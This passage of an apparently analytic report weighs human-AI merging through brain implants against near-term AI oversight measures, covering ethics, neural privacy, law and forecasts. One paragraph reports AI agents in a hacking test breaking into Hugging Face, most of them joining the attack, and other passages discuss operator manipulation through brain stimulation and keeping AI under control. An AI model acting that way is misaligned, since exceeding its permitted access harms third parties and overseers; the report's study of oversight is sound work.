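The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but opposes radical enhancement, which would raise abilities far beyond current human limits. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that some experiences are valuable for members of one species but not for those of another, so radical enhancement would cut people off from much of what gives their lives meaning. For example, a marathon matters to runners because it is hard for a human body. Someone who could cover the distance in ten minutes would be faster but would no longer be doing the activity that runners care about.

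One reply draws on the earlier comparison with growing up. Few adults enjoy what they loved at five, but nobody thinks they should have stayed children. Agar can answer that parents already know the life their children are growing into and can guide them towards it, whereas nobody could tell the first merged people what they were becoming. His argument is a good reason to go slowly and keep each step reversible. The loss he identifies is real, but he has not shown that it outweighs every possible gain.

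In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), Michael Sandel objects that the drive to enhance expresses a wish to master everything, including human nature, and leaves no room to appreciate abilities as gifts. He thinks this would weaken humility, and also solidarity, because people who think they made their own talents feel less obligation to those with fewer. People would also be held responsible for so much that it became a burden. A coach can now blame a basketball player for standing in the wrong place, but might one day blame him for being too short.

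Critics reply that nature's gifts include cancer and dementia, which nobody thinks people should accept. Sandel agrees that such diseases should be treated, because he regards medicine as restoring normal health, but his case then depends on a distinction between restoring and enhancing that is often hard to make. He was writing mainly about parents who choose their children's genes, whereas an adult who merges with AI chooses for herself. His point about responsibility applies better to implants, since an accountant who missed an error might have to explain why she had refused a device that would have caught it.

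Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) proposed a "reversal test" for objections of this kind. Anyone who thinks it would be bad to make people more intelligent should consider whether it would be good to make them less intelligent. If both changes seem bad, the objector needs to explain why the present level is best, or else may simply be attached to the status quo. The test is powerful against objections to small improvements. Agar has an answer for radical changes, which is that people have built their relationships and ambitions around roughly the abilities they have, and a huge change in either direction would disrupt both.

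### Mental privacy

Other objections concern what people could do to one another with the technology, rather than how merging would affect the person who chose it.

A device that reads the brain to carry out commands also picks up other signals. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) warn that these could reveal emotions and subconscious responses, and that users can't observe how a system interprets them. People can't hold back their brain's response to a familiar face the way they can hold back a rude remark. Companies have reasons to keep such recordings. *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, by LaCasse, quotes a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that describes brain data as an increasingly valuable resource for developing and personalizing products.

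Today's systems can't read arbitrary thoughts. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues note, even a decoder trained on hours of one person's fMRI recordings produces only a paraphrase of the words that person has in mind, and consumer headsets give only rough estimates of states such as stress. But this protection comes from the technology's limits, which the engineers who hope to make merging possible are trying to overcome.

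The best answer is to decode the signals inside the device, delete the recordings, and send out only the command. The silent password described earlier also lets users choose when decoding starts. These measures would work well for someone moving a cursor, but less well for deep integration, because an AI system can't do part of a person's thinking without receiving some of their thoughts. If the system runs in a data centre, the device has to send those thoughts there.

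### Manipulation by the operator

An AI system that faithfully did what its operator wanted could still harm its user, which is a separate danger from an unaligned system pursuing its own goals. The operator could present something to the user, measure the brain's response, adjust the next message or pulse of stimulation, and measure again. Bhattacharjee and colleagues fear that such a system could steer people towards choices that benefit a third party, and do so within milliseconds, before they knew anything had influenced them.

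Some consumer products already contain a simple version of this loop. The FRENZ Brainband and the Elemind headband monitor a sleeper's brain activity and respond with sounds meant to change it. Customers pay for these devices to help them sleep, but a company funded by advertising could use the same method to find out when its users were most likely to buy.

Defenders of integration can point out that advertisers already influence people, and that customers could choose devices whose software independent experts had inspected. But competition protects customers much less when changing suppliers requires brain surgery than when it means buying a new phone, and it gives no protection if the manipulation includes making users content with the product.

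### The pressure to adopt

People might also merge with AI because others had done so. Suppose two lawyers, A and B, compete for the same clients, and each can get an implant. The surgery, risk and dependence amount to 3 units of harm. The implant gives its user 1 unit of real benefit, such as less tedious work. It also lets the user take clients worth 5 units from a rival who has no implant. Each cell below gives A's result and then B's.

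| | B refuses | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| A adopts | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

If B refuses the implant, A gets 3 by adopting it and 0 by refusing. If B adopts, A loses 2 by adopting and 5 by refusing. A therefore does better by adopting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both adopt and end up with −2, although both would have preferred that neither did.

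More generally, let b be the real benefit to the user, a the amount the user takes from a rival, and c the cost. Everyone adopts and regrets it when

b < c < a + b

If b is greater than c, everyone adopts the implants and is better off, which is roughly what happened with reading and writing. The objection therefore depends on how much of the gain comes at other people's expense. The table also leaves out the clients. If the implants led to much better legal work, society could gain even though both lawyers lost.

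A rule can remove the trap. In the example, both lawyers do better by refusing if the penalty is above 3, and bans on doping in sport are meant to work the same way. But a ban has to cover all the competitors, and no authority can impose one on rival countries. Harvard Independent suggests that lawmakers might press ahead with brain implants, whatever the ethical consequences, for fear of falling behind. An agreement between the two lawyers wouldn't protect them from an AI system that took both their jobs. Any rule would also have to come early, because a later one couldn't return people who have already had the surgery to 0.

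### Unequal access

If only some people could afford to merge, their advantage could compound. Suppose two people earn the same salary, with pay growing 2 per cent a year, and an implant raises one person's growth to 4 per cent. After 35 years, she earns about twice as much as the other and can more easily buy the next device for herself and her children. The Harvard Independent adds that people who couldn't afford enhancement might still supply the brain data used to improve it for others.

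Technologies often become cheap, as mobile phones did, and Bostrom lists wide access among the conditions for a good posthuman future. Governments could also pay for implants, as some pay for schooling. But surgery and maintenance are harder to make cheap than electronics, and a few years' delay matters more when early users can build on their lead. However, one of the memory experiments described earlier mainly helped patients with impaired memory, and devices that worked this way would narrow the gap in memory between people.

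Agar raised a more disturbing possibility in 2013. If enhancement produced beings with a higher moral status than ordinary people, those beings might be justified in sacrificing ordinary people for their own benefit, much as people now sacrifice animals in medical research. Allen Buchanan had already argued that anyone who can reason about how to act and answer for their actions has the full rights of a person, and that greater intelligence adds nothing to those rights. His view fits how people treat one another now, since people don't generally think that a genius has more right to life than anyone else. Even if Buchanan is right, the powerful might not respect ordinary people's rights.

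### Whether BCIs could make dictatorship permanent

Jack Rafferty argued in 2020 that BCIs raise the risk of a worldwide totalitarian regime that never ends, and he developed the argument in the *Journal of Futures Studies* (Rafferty, 2021). There he counts such a regime as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers both human extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

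Dictatorships often fall because people who hide their disloyalty eventually rebel or stage a coup. With a device that read the brain, a regime could expose them before they acted. It could also use a device that wrote to the brain to punish disloyal thoughts with pain, or to make people feel affection for the state. Nuclear weapons would protect the regime from invasion. Democracies could still collapse, but dictatorships could no longer be overthrown, so the number of free countries would only go down.

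A simple model shows how much depends on that last step. Suppose that a free country has a yearly chance p of becoming a dictatorship, and a dictatorship has a yearly chance r of becoming free. In the long run, the share of countries that are free settles at

r / (p + r)

If p is 1 per cent and r is 2 per cent, two-thirds of countries are free. If r falls to 0.1 per cent, the share drops to about 9 per cent. If r is zero, 37 per cent of the countries that started out free are still free after a century, and eventually none are.

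In 2020 Rafferty put the risk over the next hundred years at about 1 per cent, by multiplying five estimates. They were a 70 per cent chance that the necessary devices come into wide use, a 30 per cent chance that some government uses them to control its population, a 5 per cent chance that such rule spreads worldwide, and 90 per cent each for its reaching everyone and lasting indefinitely:

0.7 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.0085

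Higher estimates gave 5.4 per cent. Rafferty called the lower figures conservative but was only moderately confident that they were right to within a factor of ten. That caution seems fair, because small disagreements multiply. Halving the first three estimates reduces the result to about a tenth of a per cent. Expert forecasts of BCIs have also been too optimistic. In a 2011 survey that Rafferty used, 64 per cent of researchers expected BCI-controlled prostheses to be on the market within ten years, but they were not.

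For the argument to work, the devices would have to be cheap and safe enough for almost everyone to have one, and precise enough to detect and change political attitudes in people who were trying to resist. Present decoders need their users' cooperation. Brain stimulation for home use has begun to reach patients, and *The Brain-Computer Interface Race Is On* (Hethcoat, 2026) reports that the FDA approved the first prescription device of this kind in December 2025. That device treats depression and is very far from being able to instill loyalty to a government.

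The regime would also need a way to implant the devices. A government that could force brain surgery on a whole population would already have nearly total control. Rafferty describes a more plausible route, in which people adopt implants willingly, for health or to keep up with their colleagues, and a government later takes over the devices. Finally, the people who run the system could use it against the dictator. Rafferty replies that a regime might alter its elite too, but whoever altered them would then hold the power.

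Cameras, phones and AI systems that analyse what people write could do much of the surveillance without implants, so the special danger of BCIs is that they could write to the brain. The argument is too speculative to support a numerical forecast, but it gives a good reason to insist, before implants become common, that nobody can change what an implant does to the brain without the user's knowledge.

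### What the public thinks

*Computer chip technology* (Simeon, 2024) reports a YouGov survey in 17 countries and regions in which only one in five people said they would consider having a computer chip implanted in their brains if the technology became commercially available. Men (25 per cent) were more willing than women (15 per cent). As Simeon reports it, the question did not include the chip's purpose, so some respondents may have had a medical device in mind.

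Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) surveyed 10,260 adults in the United States about the widespread use of chip implants to improve people's cognitive abilities. Of these, 56 per cent thought it would be a bad idea for society, 13 per cent thought it would be a good one, and the rest were unsure. Nearly two-thirds considered it "meddling with nature", according to Gizmodo.

Six in ten Americans surveyed said that brain implants would be more acceptable if people could turn them on and off. *Most people say they’re cool with having chips implanted in their brains* (Vanian, 2022) reported that they would consider such an implant, which overstates the result because someone can find implants more acceptable and still reject them.

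In an earlier Pew survey, from March 2016, 63 per cent of Americans thought that people who received enhancements would feel superior to those who hadn't, according to UPI (2016). That survey covered two other enhancements as well as brain chips, and respondents were evenly divided on whether such enhancements meddled with nature. Because the two surveys were worded differently, they don't show whether opposition has grown.

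More recent evidence comes from a citizens' jury of 20 people who discussed neurotechnology at length. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, commissioned the jury in March 2026. Mondaq's *Neurodata On The Regulatory Radar* reports that the jurors' top two priorities were freedom of choice and control. They were surprised that British law does not automatically give brain data the stronger protection it gives "special category" data, and they wanted a new legal category for brain data. Twenty people can't represent a country, but their views are better informed than quick survey answers.

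### The law on brain data

International rules are new and weak. In November 2025, the 194 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. According to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*, the recommendation urges governments to protect mental privacy, give people fair access to treatments, and prevent misuse by businesses and employers. It also warns of products that influence behaviour or encourage dependence. But the recommendation isn't legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* notes.

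In 2021, Chile amended its constitution to require the law to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of its headsets. The case showed that the amendment could help an individual against a foreign company, though Girardi had promoted the amendment and knew his rights far better than most customers.

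The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. In *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, Antonopoulos explains that the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that collect or share brain data unfairly or deceptively, but only case by case, and that it can't regulate medical devices. The MIND Act, a bill three Democratic senators proposed in September 2025, would direct the commission to study the gaps in the law.

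By March 2026, ten US states had drafted their own bills on neural data and four had passed them, according to Mondaq's *You Read My Mind*. HeadTopics' *Neurodatos* lists the four states with such protection as Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut. Colorado's law, the first, took effect in August 2024. It adds information from measurements of the brain, the spinal cord or the nerves elsewhere in the body to the "sensitive data" that companies must treat with special care.

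Colorado's definition has a large gap, however. The law protects biological data, including neural data, only if someone uses or intends to use them to identify a person. A company that already knew its customer's identity and used the recordings only to work out her mood could argue that the law didn't apply.

In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, the law professor Daniel Solove (2026) considers it insufficient to add neural data to an existing list of sensitive data, as most of these states have done. Companies can infer moods and intentions from a person's typing, voice or eye movements, and a law about nerve signals does not cover those inferences. Privacy laws also mostly regulate who may hold information, so they offer little protection against a device that manipulates its user without sharing any data.

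### A duty of loyalty

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that AI systems that interpret and act on brain activity should owe their users fiduciary duties, like those a lawyer owes a client. These duties would cover manipulation as well as privacy. The law imposes them where one side has power over another who can't easily check how that power is used. A patient can't judge every decision a surgeon makes, and a BCI user knows even less about how a program interprets their brain signals.

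The proposal would give the system three duties. Loyalty would require it to act entirely for the user's benefit, so it couldn't steer her towards an advertiser's product. Care would require it to interpret her signals competently and avoid harming her, and confidentiality would restrict what information it shared. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want engineers to build these duties into the technology through training and a "guardian" model that enforces them. Legislation and outside oversight would support the technical measures.

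A program can't pay damages or lose a licence, so the duties would have to bind the company behind it. They would then conflict with the duties directors already owe to shareholders, who may profit when the company exploits its users. Lina Khan and David Pozen identified this conflict in 2019, when they criticized a similar proposal for social media companies. Lawmakers could settle it by putting users first, but some companies would then lose their main source of income.

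Loyalty is also harder to define for an AI system that is part of someone's thinking. A lawyer's client already has wishes before they meet, whereas a deeply integrated system would help form the wishes it was supposed to serve. If a user felt like quitting her job, the system might have to decide whether to help her quit, calm her down or leave her alone, and each choice would influence what she wanted next. A rule against serving third parties is much easier to enforce than a general duty to act in her interests, because a court can examine who paid the company and what it did in return.

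## Why the scenario is ranked below systems that can be built now

Lawmakers could impose a duty of loyalty on the makers of brain devices within a year or two, but nobody knows how to merge a person with an AI system. Most people who plan for advanced AI focus on measures that lawmakers and companies can take now, and either treat merging as a distant possibility or leave it out.

### What people can build now

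Near-term infrastructure consists of the physical and institutional systems people can already build to run AI and keep it under control. The physical part is mainly data centres, chips and power supplies. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* ranked Colossus 2, which belongs to Musk's company xAI, first. Its capacity is about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor.

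The institutional part includes testing, audits, incident reporting, law, and permissions for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company and test its systems. Anthropic committed to this and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and external auditors. Courts cannot enforce the accord, which the Associated Press described as a plan for the companies to "self-police".

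In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, Weyl, Evans and White argue that spending on institutions is a tiny fraction of spending on making AI more capable. One danger they describe is "execution without verification". When AI makes text, images and code almost free, people's capacity to check them becomes the scarce resource. Advocates of merging worry about the same shortage and want to solve it by making each person faster. Weyl and colleagues would instead give people better ways to establish who made something and who vouches for it.

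Licklider's career is a precedent for building the infrastructure first. After he wrote about symbiosis, he joined ARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, where he promoted and funded the shared computing that he had listed among the prerequisites for symbiosis. Weyl and colleagues credit him with leading the project that became ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, but this overstates his role, since he left the agency in 1964, five years before the network carried its first message.

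Systems that can be built now can also do harm. India's digital identity and payment systems gave hundreds of millions of people access to financial services. But when the identity system failed to recognize people, some of the poorest lost their food rations or pensions.

### Whether planners consider merging at all

Published scenario exercises give merging little or no place in their basic designs. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers policymakers five futures based on six uncertainties: AI's capability, who has access to it, security, adoption, the loss of jobs, and cooperation between countries. None of these uncertainties is about links to the brain, and the summaries of the five futures don't mention such links. The scenarios do cover the worry behind merging, that people might lose their part in decisions. In one, people stay "in the loop"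 for most tasks, and in another, AI pushes them out. In both, people remain separate from the AI they work with.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* sorts five scenarios by whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one dominant organization controls the technology. Each scenario has two endings. Merging could in principle occur in any of them, but the centre does not use it to distinguish them.

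The Foresight Institute described two futures it considered neglected. In "Tool AI", people get most of the benefits of AI from powerful systems that assist them without acting independently. In "d/acc", decentralized groups concentrate on technologies that help people defend themselves. The institute's announcement doesn't mention merging, although Buterin, who has written favourably about merging, contributed to the d/acc scenario. Marblestone and Kording, whose studies of neural recording are discussed earlier in this report, contributed to the Tool AI scenario. A member of the project team later commented that people seemed to see Tool AI mainly as an interim solution that would keep other options open. Merging could be one of those options.

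These omissions are weak evidence about whether merging is possible. The British scenarios stop at 2030, which is earlier than almost any forecast for merging. The omissions do suggest that planners don't expect the decisions of the next few years to depend on it. But the Government Office for Science says that scenarios should expose blind spots, and an exercise can't do this for a possibility its designers never considered.

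### Five meanings of "speculative"

People who call merging speculative may mean that it is ill-defined, that nobody has demonstrated the mechanism, that nobody can say when it will arrive, that people working towards it get no early feedback, or that no present decision depends on it. A project can have one of these problems without the others. Embedded evaluators are a useful comparison because they are also new.

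Merging is poorly defined because its advocates have not settled whether the person or the AI system would have the final say. Embedded evaluators have a clearer job, although companies still have to decide which systems the evaluators may test, what they may publish and whether they can delay a release. Negotiators can also use the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model, since it has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s.

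Engineers would need to show both that a mind can be linked to an AI system and that the link gives the person more control than before. Armstrong and Sotala, who classified predictions about AI, use the word "plan" for a claim that if people decide to do a certain thing, they will achieve a particular goal. Such a plan can fail because people can't carry it out or because carrying it out doesn't achieve the goal.

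The first demonstration is a long way off. Ignacio Saez, who directs a neurophysiology laboratory at Mount Sinai in New York, says that decoding thought is fundamentally different from decoding movement. According to Infobae's *Cuál es la próxima frontera en las interfaces cerebro-computadora* (2026), a compact, stable and well-mapped area of the brain represents movement. Attention, memory and emotion involve large networks that can reorganize within seconds, so the same pattern of activity can mean different things in different contexts. A decoder trained to interpret a pattern in the morning might misread it that afternoon.

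The Sociable's *Dystopian mind-reading, brain control tech is not imminent* (2026) quotes a similar judgment from Stanford University's annual review of emerging technologies, which says that scientists understand how neural circuits work in only a few areas of the brain. In the same article, the Stanford researcher Surya Ganguli describes experiments that used AI and lasers to write a pattern of activity into a mouse's brain and make the mouse perceive something that wasn't there. This shows that it is possible to write precise patterns of activity into a mammal's brain, although perception, as explained earlier, is the easiest case.

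Companies can let outside evaluators in, so the feasibility of embedding them doesn't need to be demonstrated. But nobody has shown that evaluators would notice a serious danger in a system more capable than they are, so their ability to do this is speculative too.

The two projects differ more sharply in the feedback they provide. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. By late August, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had published an independent investigation that found about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Outside experts could therefore learn within weeks what had gone wrong and what to look for next time.

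Work on implants also produces quick feedback about accuracy, infection and wear. It can't yet show whether a merged person would keep their values or their control over the AI system. People might learn this only after someone had merged, and they would have to rely partly on that person's word, even though the device might have changed the person's judgment.

Few present decisions depend on whether human minds will merge with AI. A government deciding whether to require audits or approve a power station has the same reasons to do so whether merging arrives in 2070 or never. The exceptions are decisions about brain data and implant security, which companies are already making for their patients. By contrast, a company developing current AI systems has to decide how much outside testing to allow before it releases its next model.

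### How earlier forecasts turned out

Uncertainty about the date matters more because forecasters have a poor record. In April 2017, Musk estimated that people without disabilities could use the technology in eight to ten years. That period ends in April 2027, and Neuralink is still preparing its pivotal trial in patients. The estimate will almost certainly prove wrong, as MIT Technology Review predicted. But Musk made it depend partly on when regulators gave approval, as Fortune (2017) noted, so he can blame them for a delay.

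Musk also gave a shorter estimate that is easier to check. Entrepreneur magazine quoted him as aiming to bring a product for certain severe brain injuries to market in about four years, which meant 2021. Neuralink did not implant a device in a person until January 2024, and nine and a half years after the interview it still had nothing on sale. The work has therefore taken at least 2.4 times as long as he hoped. If the longer estimate slipped by the same factor, healthy people would get the devices between about 2036 and 2041 at the earliest. One missed target is a poor basis for a forecast, but the delay is not surprising. GeekWire called Musk "characteristically overoptimistic" at the time.

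In 1999 Kurzweil made predictions about life in 2019, which a blogger later divided into 105 statements and sent to volunteers to assess. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, the 34 who replied judged 12 per cent of the statements true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false, and could not decide about the rest. A similar assessment had found about half of his predictions for 2009 right. His accuracy therefore fell from roughly a half for predictions ten years ahead to a quarter for those twenty years ahead, and he predicted a merge in 2045 forty years in advance.

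The assessment was informal, and missing a date doesn't always mean misjudging the technology. Kurzweil predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely by 2019. Both predictions were wrong that year but came true for a time in 2020, when the pandemic gave people a reason to use tools they already had. His worst failures included several predictions about virtual reality that depended on new wearable hardware, which is a bad sign for a forecast that depends on hardware inside the brain.

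Kurzweil's forecast for AI has held up much better. In 2024 he told Science Friday that he was keeping his dates of 2029 and 2045, and that most people now expected AI to reach the first milestone sooner than he did. His publisher's summary of his latest book puts the arrival of superintelligence between those dates, in the 2030s. Even if he is right about everything, people will have to live for years beside separate machines that are more capable than they are, and will need some way other than merging to keep those machines under control in the meantime.

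Newer forecasts seem closer to coming true because they are more modest. In *The mind becomes readable*, Amazon's chief technology officer, Vogels, expects BCIs that need no surgery to become part of daily life by the end of the decade. The neuroscientist Rajesh Rao told a conference that everyday uses could arrive within ten years, according to Pulzo's *Dan fecha en la que los celulares se podrían manejar*. Both mainly mean controlling phones and computers. Vogels's best evidence is an experiment in which Meta and several European laboratories recorded the brain's magnetic fields while people typed, and identified 61 per cent of the words after training a model on 90 hours of recordings. The scanner they used is much too large to wear. A portable version would serve as a new kind of keyboard, which could change daily life without bringing people much closer to merging with AI.

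The history of brain devices also suggests a long wait between a first success and general use. Surgeons first tried to restore hearing with electrodes in 1957, and the FDA approved a cochlear implant for adults in 1984. Patients received early versions of deep brain stimulation in the late 1960s, but the FDA did not approve it for tremor until 1997. Those delays, of 27 and about 30 years, are counted from a demonstration in a person, and nobody has yet written an idea into a human brain. If someone did so in 2030, a similar delay would put the first approved medical device in the late 2050s.

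### Comparing pace and money

AI has been improving much faster than brain devices. METR estimates the length of the tasks, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes about half the time. The Government Office for Science reports a rise from about 4 minutes to 12 hours by February 2026. It dates the lower figure to March 2024, but METR's result of about 4 minutes belongs to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Using the earlier date, the length grew 180-fold in 35 months:

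log₂ 180 ≈ 7.5 doublings

35 / 7.5 ≈ 4.7 months per doubling

Recent progress has been somewhat quicker. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic put the doubling time for the length of AI tasks at roughly four months, and the UK AI Security Institute reached a similar figure. The number of neurons that scientists can record at once has doubled about every seven years. At these rates, the length of AI tasks would double about 21 times while the number of recorded neurons doubled once.

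Twenty-one doublings would multiply 12 hours by about two million. The resulting tasks would take one person some 12,000 years of full-time work, so the trend can't meaningfully continue that long. METR already considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Most of the tasks also come from software, and a system that succeeds half the time may be useless where mistakes do serious harm. The comparison still makes it likely that AI will change a great deal before the hardware for merging changes much.

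The difference in spending is also very large. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined $725 billion or so on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Merge Labs raised $252 million, about 1/2,900 of that amount.

This comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets a year's spending by four companies against a single investment in a start-up. Vogels reports that Chinese companies working on brain interfaces raised more than 4.6 billion yuan (roughly $650 million) in six months, nearly three times their total for 2025. A rough estimate from 2022 put worldwide spending on non-drug brain technologies at $4 billion a year. By that estimate, the four companies spend about 180 times as much as the whole field.

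Neither ratio shows which project matters more. METR's measure and a count of neurons have different units, and doubling one isn't worth the same as doubling the other. If a few thousand well-placed electrodes were enough for a merge, the slow growth in the neuron count would hardly matter. Spending reflects what investors expect to earn, which can differ greatly from what a project is worth to everyone. For example, the campaign to eradicate smallpox, which killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century, cost about $300 million.

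A large budget can be a reason to spend additional money elsewhere. Another $100 million would pay for little more than an hour of the four firms' construction, but it could transform a small organization that audits AI systems. Spending on data centres therefore doesn't show that near-term infrastructure as a whole has enough money, and if Weyl and colleagues are right, the institutions meant to supervise those data centres have far too little.

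### Estimating priority

A better comparison estimates how much good a given sum would do. One simple version is

priority = p × d × s / c

where p is the chance that the project matters by a chosen date, d is the share of the stakes that the money would secure if it does matter, s is the size of the stakes and c is the cost.

Suppose a donor who wants to keep people in control of AI has $100 million to spend on either embedded evaluators or research towards merging. Both projects then have the same stakes, say 100 units, and the same cost, set to 1. The percentages below are invented to show how the calculation works.

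| | Evaluators, by 2035 | Merging, by 2035 | Evaluators, by 2060 | Merging, by 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it matters | 50% | 1% | 70% | 40% |
| Difference the money makes | 1% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Stakes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cost | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Priority | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

By 2035, money spent on evaluators is expected to do 25 times as much good as money spent on merging, even on the table's assumption that spending on merging would do twice as much good if merging mattered. To reverse the ranking at that date, the donor would have to put the chance that merging matters above 25 per cent, rather than at 1 per cent. Moving the date to 2060 reverses the ranking without changing the other assumptions about merging. Disagreements about priorities may therefore come from disagreements about how far ahead to look or how soon merging could work.

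However, the result for 2060 is fragile, because the 40 per cent assumes that people stay in control of AI until merging becomes possible. If there is a one in five chance that they lose control first, merging's score falls to 0.64 and evaluators lead again.

The difference that the money makes could also be negative, because a device that writes to the brain would give a badly aligned AI system a new way to control people. Suppose that research towards merging has a 60 per cent chance of improving the outcome by 2 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of worsening it by 3 per cent. The expected difference is

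0.6 × 2% − 0.4 × 3% = 0

and the priority is zero at any date, whatever the stakes. This makes the sign of d the most important thing to find out about merging, and it is also among the hardest to measure.

Assigning higher stakes to merging probably does not change the ranking much. An advocate who shares Bostrom's hopes for posthuman life could argue that merging has far higher stakes than avoiding a disaster. If they were more than 25 times as high, merging would rank higher even by 2035. But losing control of AI would probably also destroy the chance of a good posthuman future, so anything that prevents that loss protects the same stakes. The advocate therefore has to raise s for both projects.

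*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* reports a similar but rougher exercise, in which participants ranked six approaches by development time, cost, feasibility and impact on alignment. They ranked the approaches they thought would help most as the slowest and least feasible. The approach closest to merging was what they called cyborgism, which interleaves human and AI thinking. They expected it to be slow and difficult too, but without a correspondingly large benefit.

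These rankings are weak evidence because they came from a two-hour workshop where participants chose which factor to rank. Nobody chose cost, so the organizers quickly ranked it themselves. The participants recommended that researchers keep exploring all six approaches, because an unlikely one might matter a great deal. That possibility is a good reason to fund some research on brain interfaces, but it doesn't justify making merging the main plan.

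### Reasons to start on merging anyway

If merging takes decades to develop, starting when people need it would be too late. This is the best reason to start early, and it applies most strongly to work that can't be sped up later with more money, such as following patients for many years. Medical funding already covers much of that work. The case is weaker for research needed only to merge healthy people with AI, since nobody yet knows which kind of device to develop.

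Pugnet is more urgent, expecting outside control of AI to hold for only a few more years. But if the devices take decades, that control would end before people could merge with AI. People who want to merge would then need control to last much longer, which gives them a strong reason to support audits and evaluators now.

*Biological superintelligence* suggests that AI systems below human level could speed up science and engineering, and that people could direct this help towards enhancing brains before anyone builds human-level AI. A commenter replied that neither uploading nor a good brain-computer interface was likely to come first, but said they had no citations at hand.

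AI already helps to decode brain signals, and it could help design electrodes, proteins and experiments. It can't make patients age faster. Suppose that a merge would take 30 years of work at today's pace, of which 12 consist of trials and follow-up in people. If AI made everything else ten times as fast, the work would still take

18/10 + 12 = 13.8 years

Regulators could shorten the 12 years by accepting evidence from animals or simulations, but they would have good reason to hesitate over a device that writes to healthy brains.

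The prospect of help from AI also weakens the argument for starting early. Suppose AI doubles the speed of the same 30-year project from 2036. A team that starts in 2026 does 10 years' worth of the work by then and the remaining 20 years' worth in another 10, so it finishes in 2046. A team that starts in 2036 finishes in 2051. The early team finishes only five years sooner and has to pay for a decade of work with poorer tools. Both schedules also depend on AI that can double the pace of neuroscience and is still safe to use, so working oversight of AI has to come before the implant.

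Another objection is that if governments and safety researchers ignore merging, companies will design it. Companies are already choosing who keeps the recordings from their implants, whether a device works without an internet connection and who can change its settings. Such choices can be hard to undo once surgeons have implanted thousands of devices. Vogels notes that Britain is spending £69 million on new ways to connect with neural circuits and that Japan has an even more ambitious programme, but funding the technology doesn't control its design. The danger is real, but the remedy is to set rules for the devices, which doesn't require speeding up merging.

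### Steps that serve both aims

Some measures, such as rules on brain data, would help patients and people worried about AI now and would also make a later merge safer. Existing laws are patchy, but a good rule could require every device to use the local decoding described earlier. Companies would still want data from many users to improve their decoders. Weyl and colleagues recommend methods that let several parties compute a shared result without showing one another their data. In one such method, federated learning, each device trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends back only the changes to the model. Those changes can still leak some information, so companies would need additional safeguards.

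Security standards are even more urgent for devices that write to the brain than for those that only record from it, because a stolen recording violates someone's privacy but a hijacked stimulator could injure them. Heart devices have already proved vulnerable. In 2017, the FDA announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States after researchers found that someone nearby with the right equipment could change their settings. Patients had to visit a clinic to get the update. Since 2023, US law has required makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws.

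A standard for brain devices could go further by requiring a hardware limit on stimulation that no software could exceed, and a switch that works without the company's help. The device could also keep a record of every change it made to brain activity, which independent investigators could inspect if something went wrong. If an AI agent controlled the stimulation, it would need permission from the user or a doctor for anything outside an agreed range, just as an agent that handles someone's money should need permission for a large payment.

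Companies could report faults and attacks to the kind of public body that collects AI incident reports. Investigators would then see problems that occur only when an AI system and an implant work together, which a medical or AI regulator might miss on its own. These reports would also supply some of the early feedback that merging now lacks. If AI-controlled stimulators kept changing patients' moods or choices in unintended ways, researchers would have evidence against closer coupling long before anyone tried to merge.
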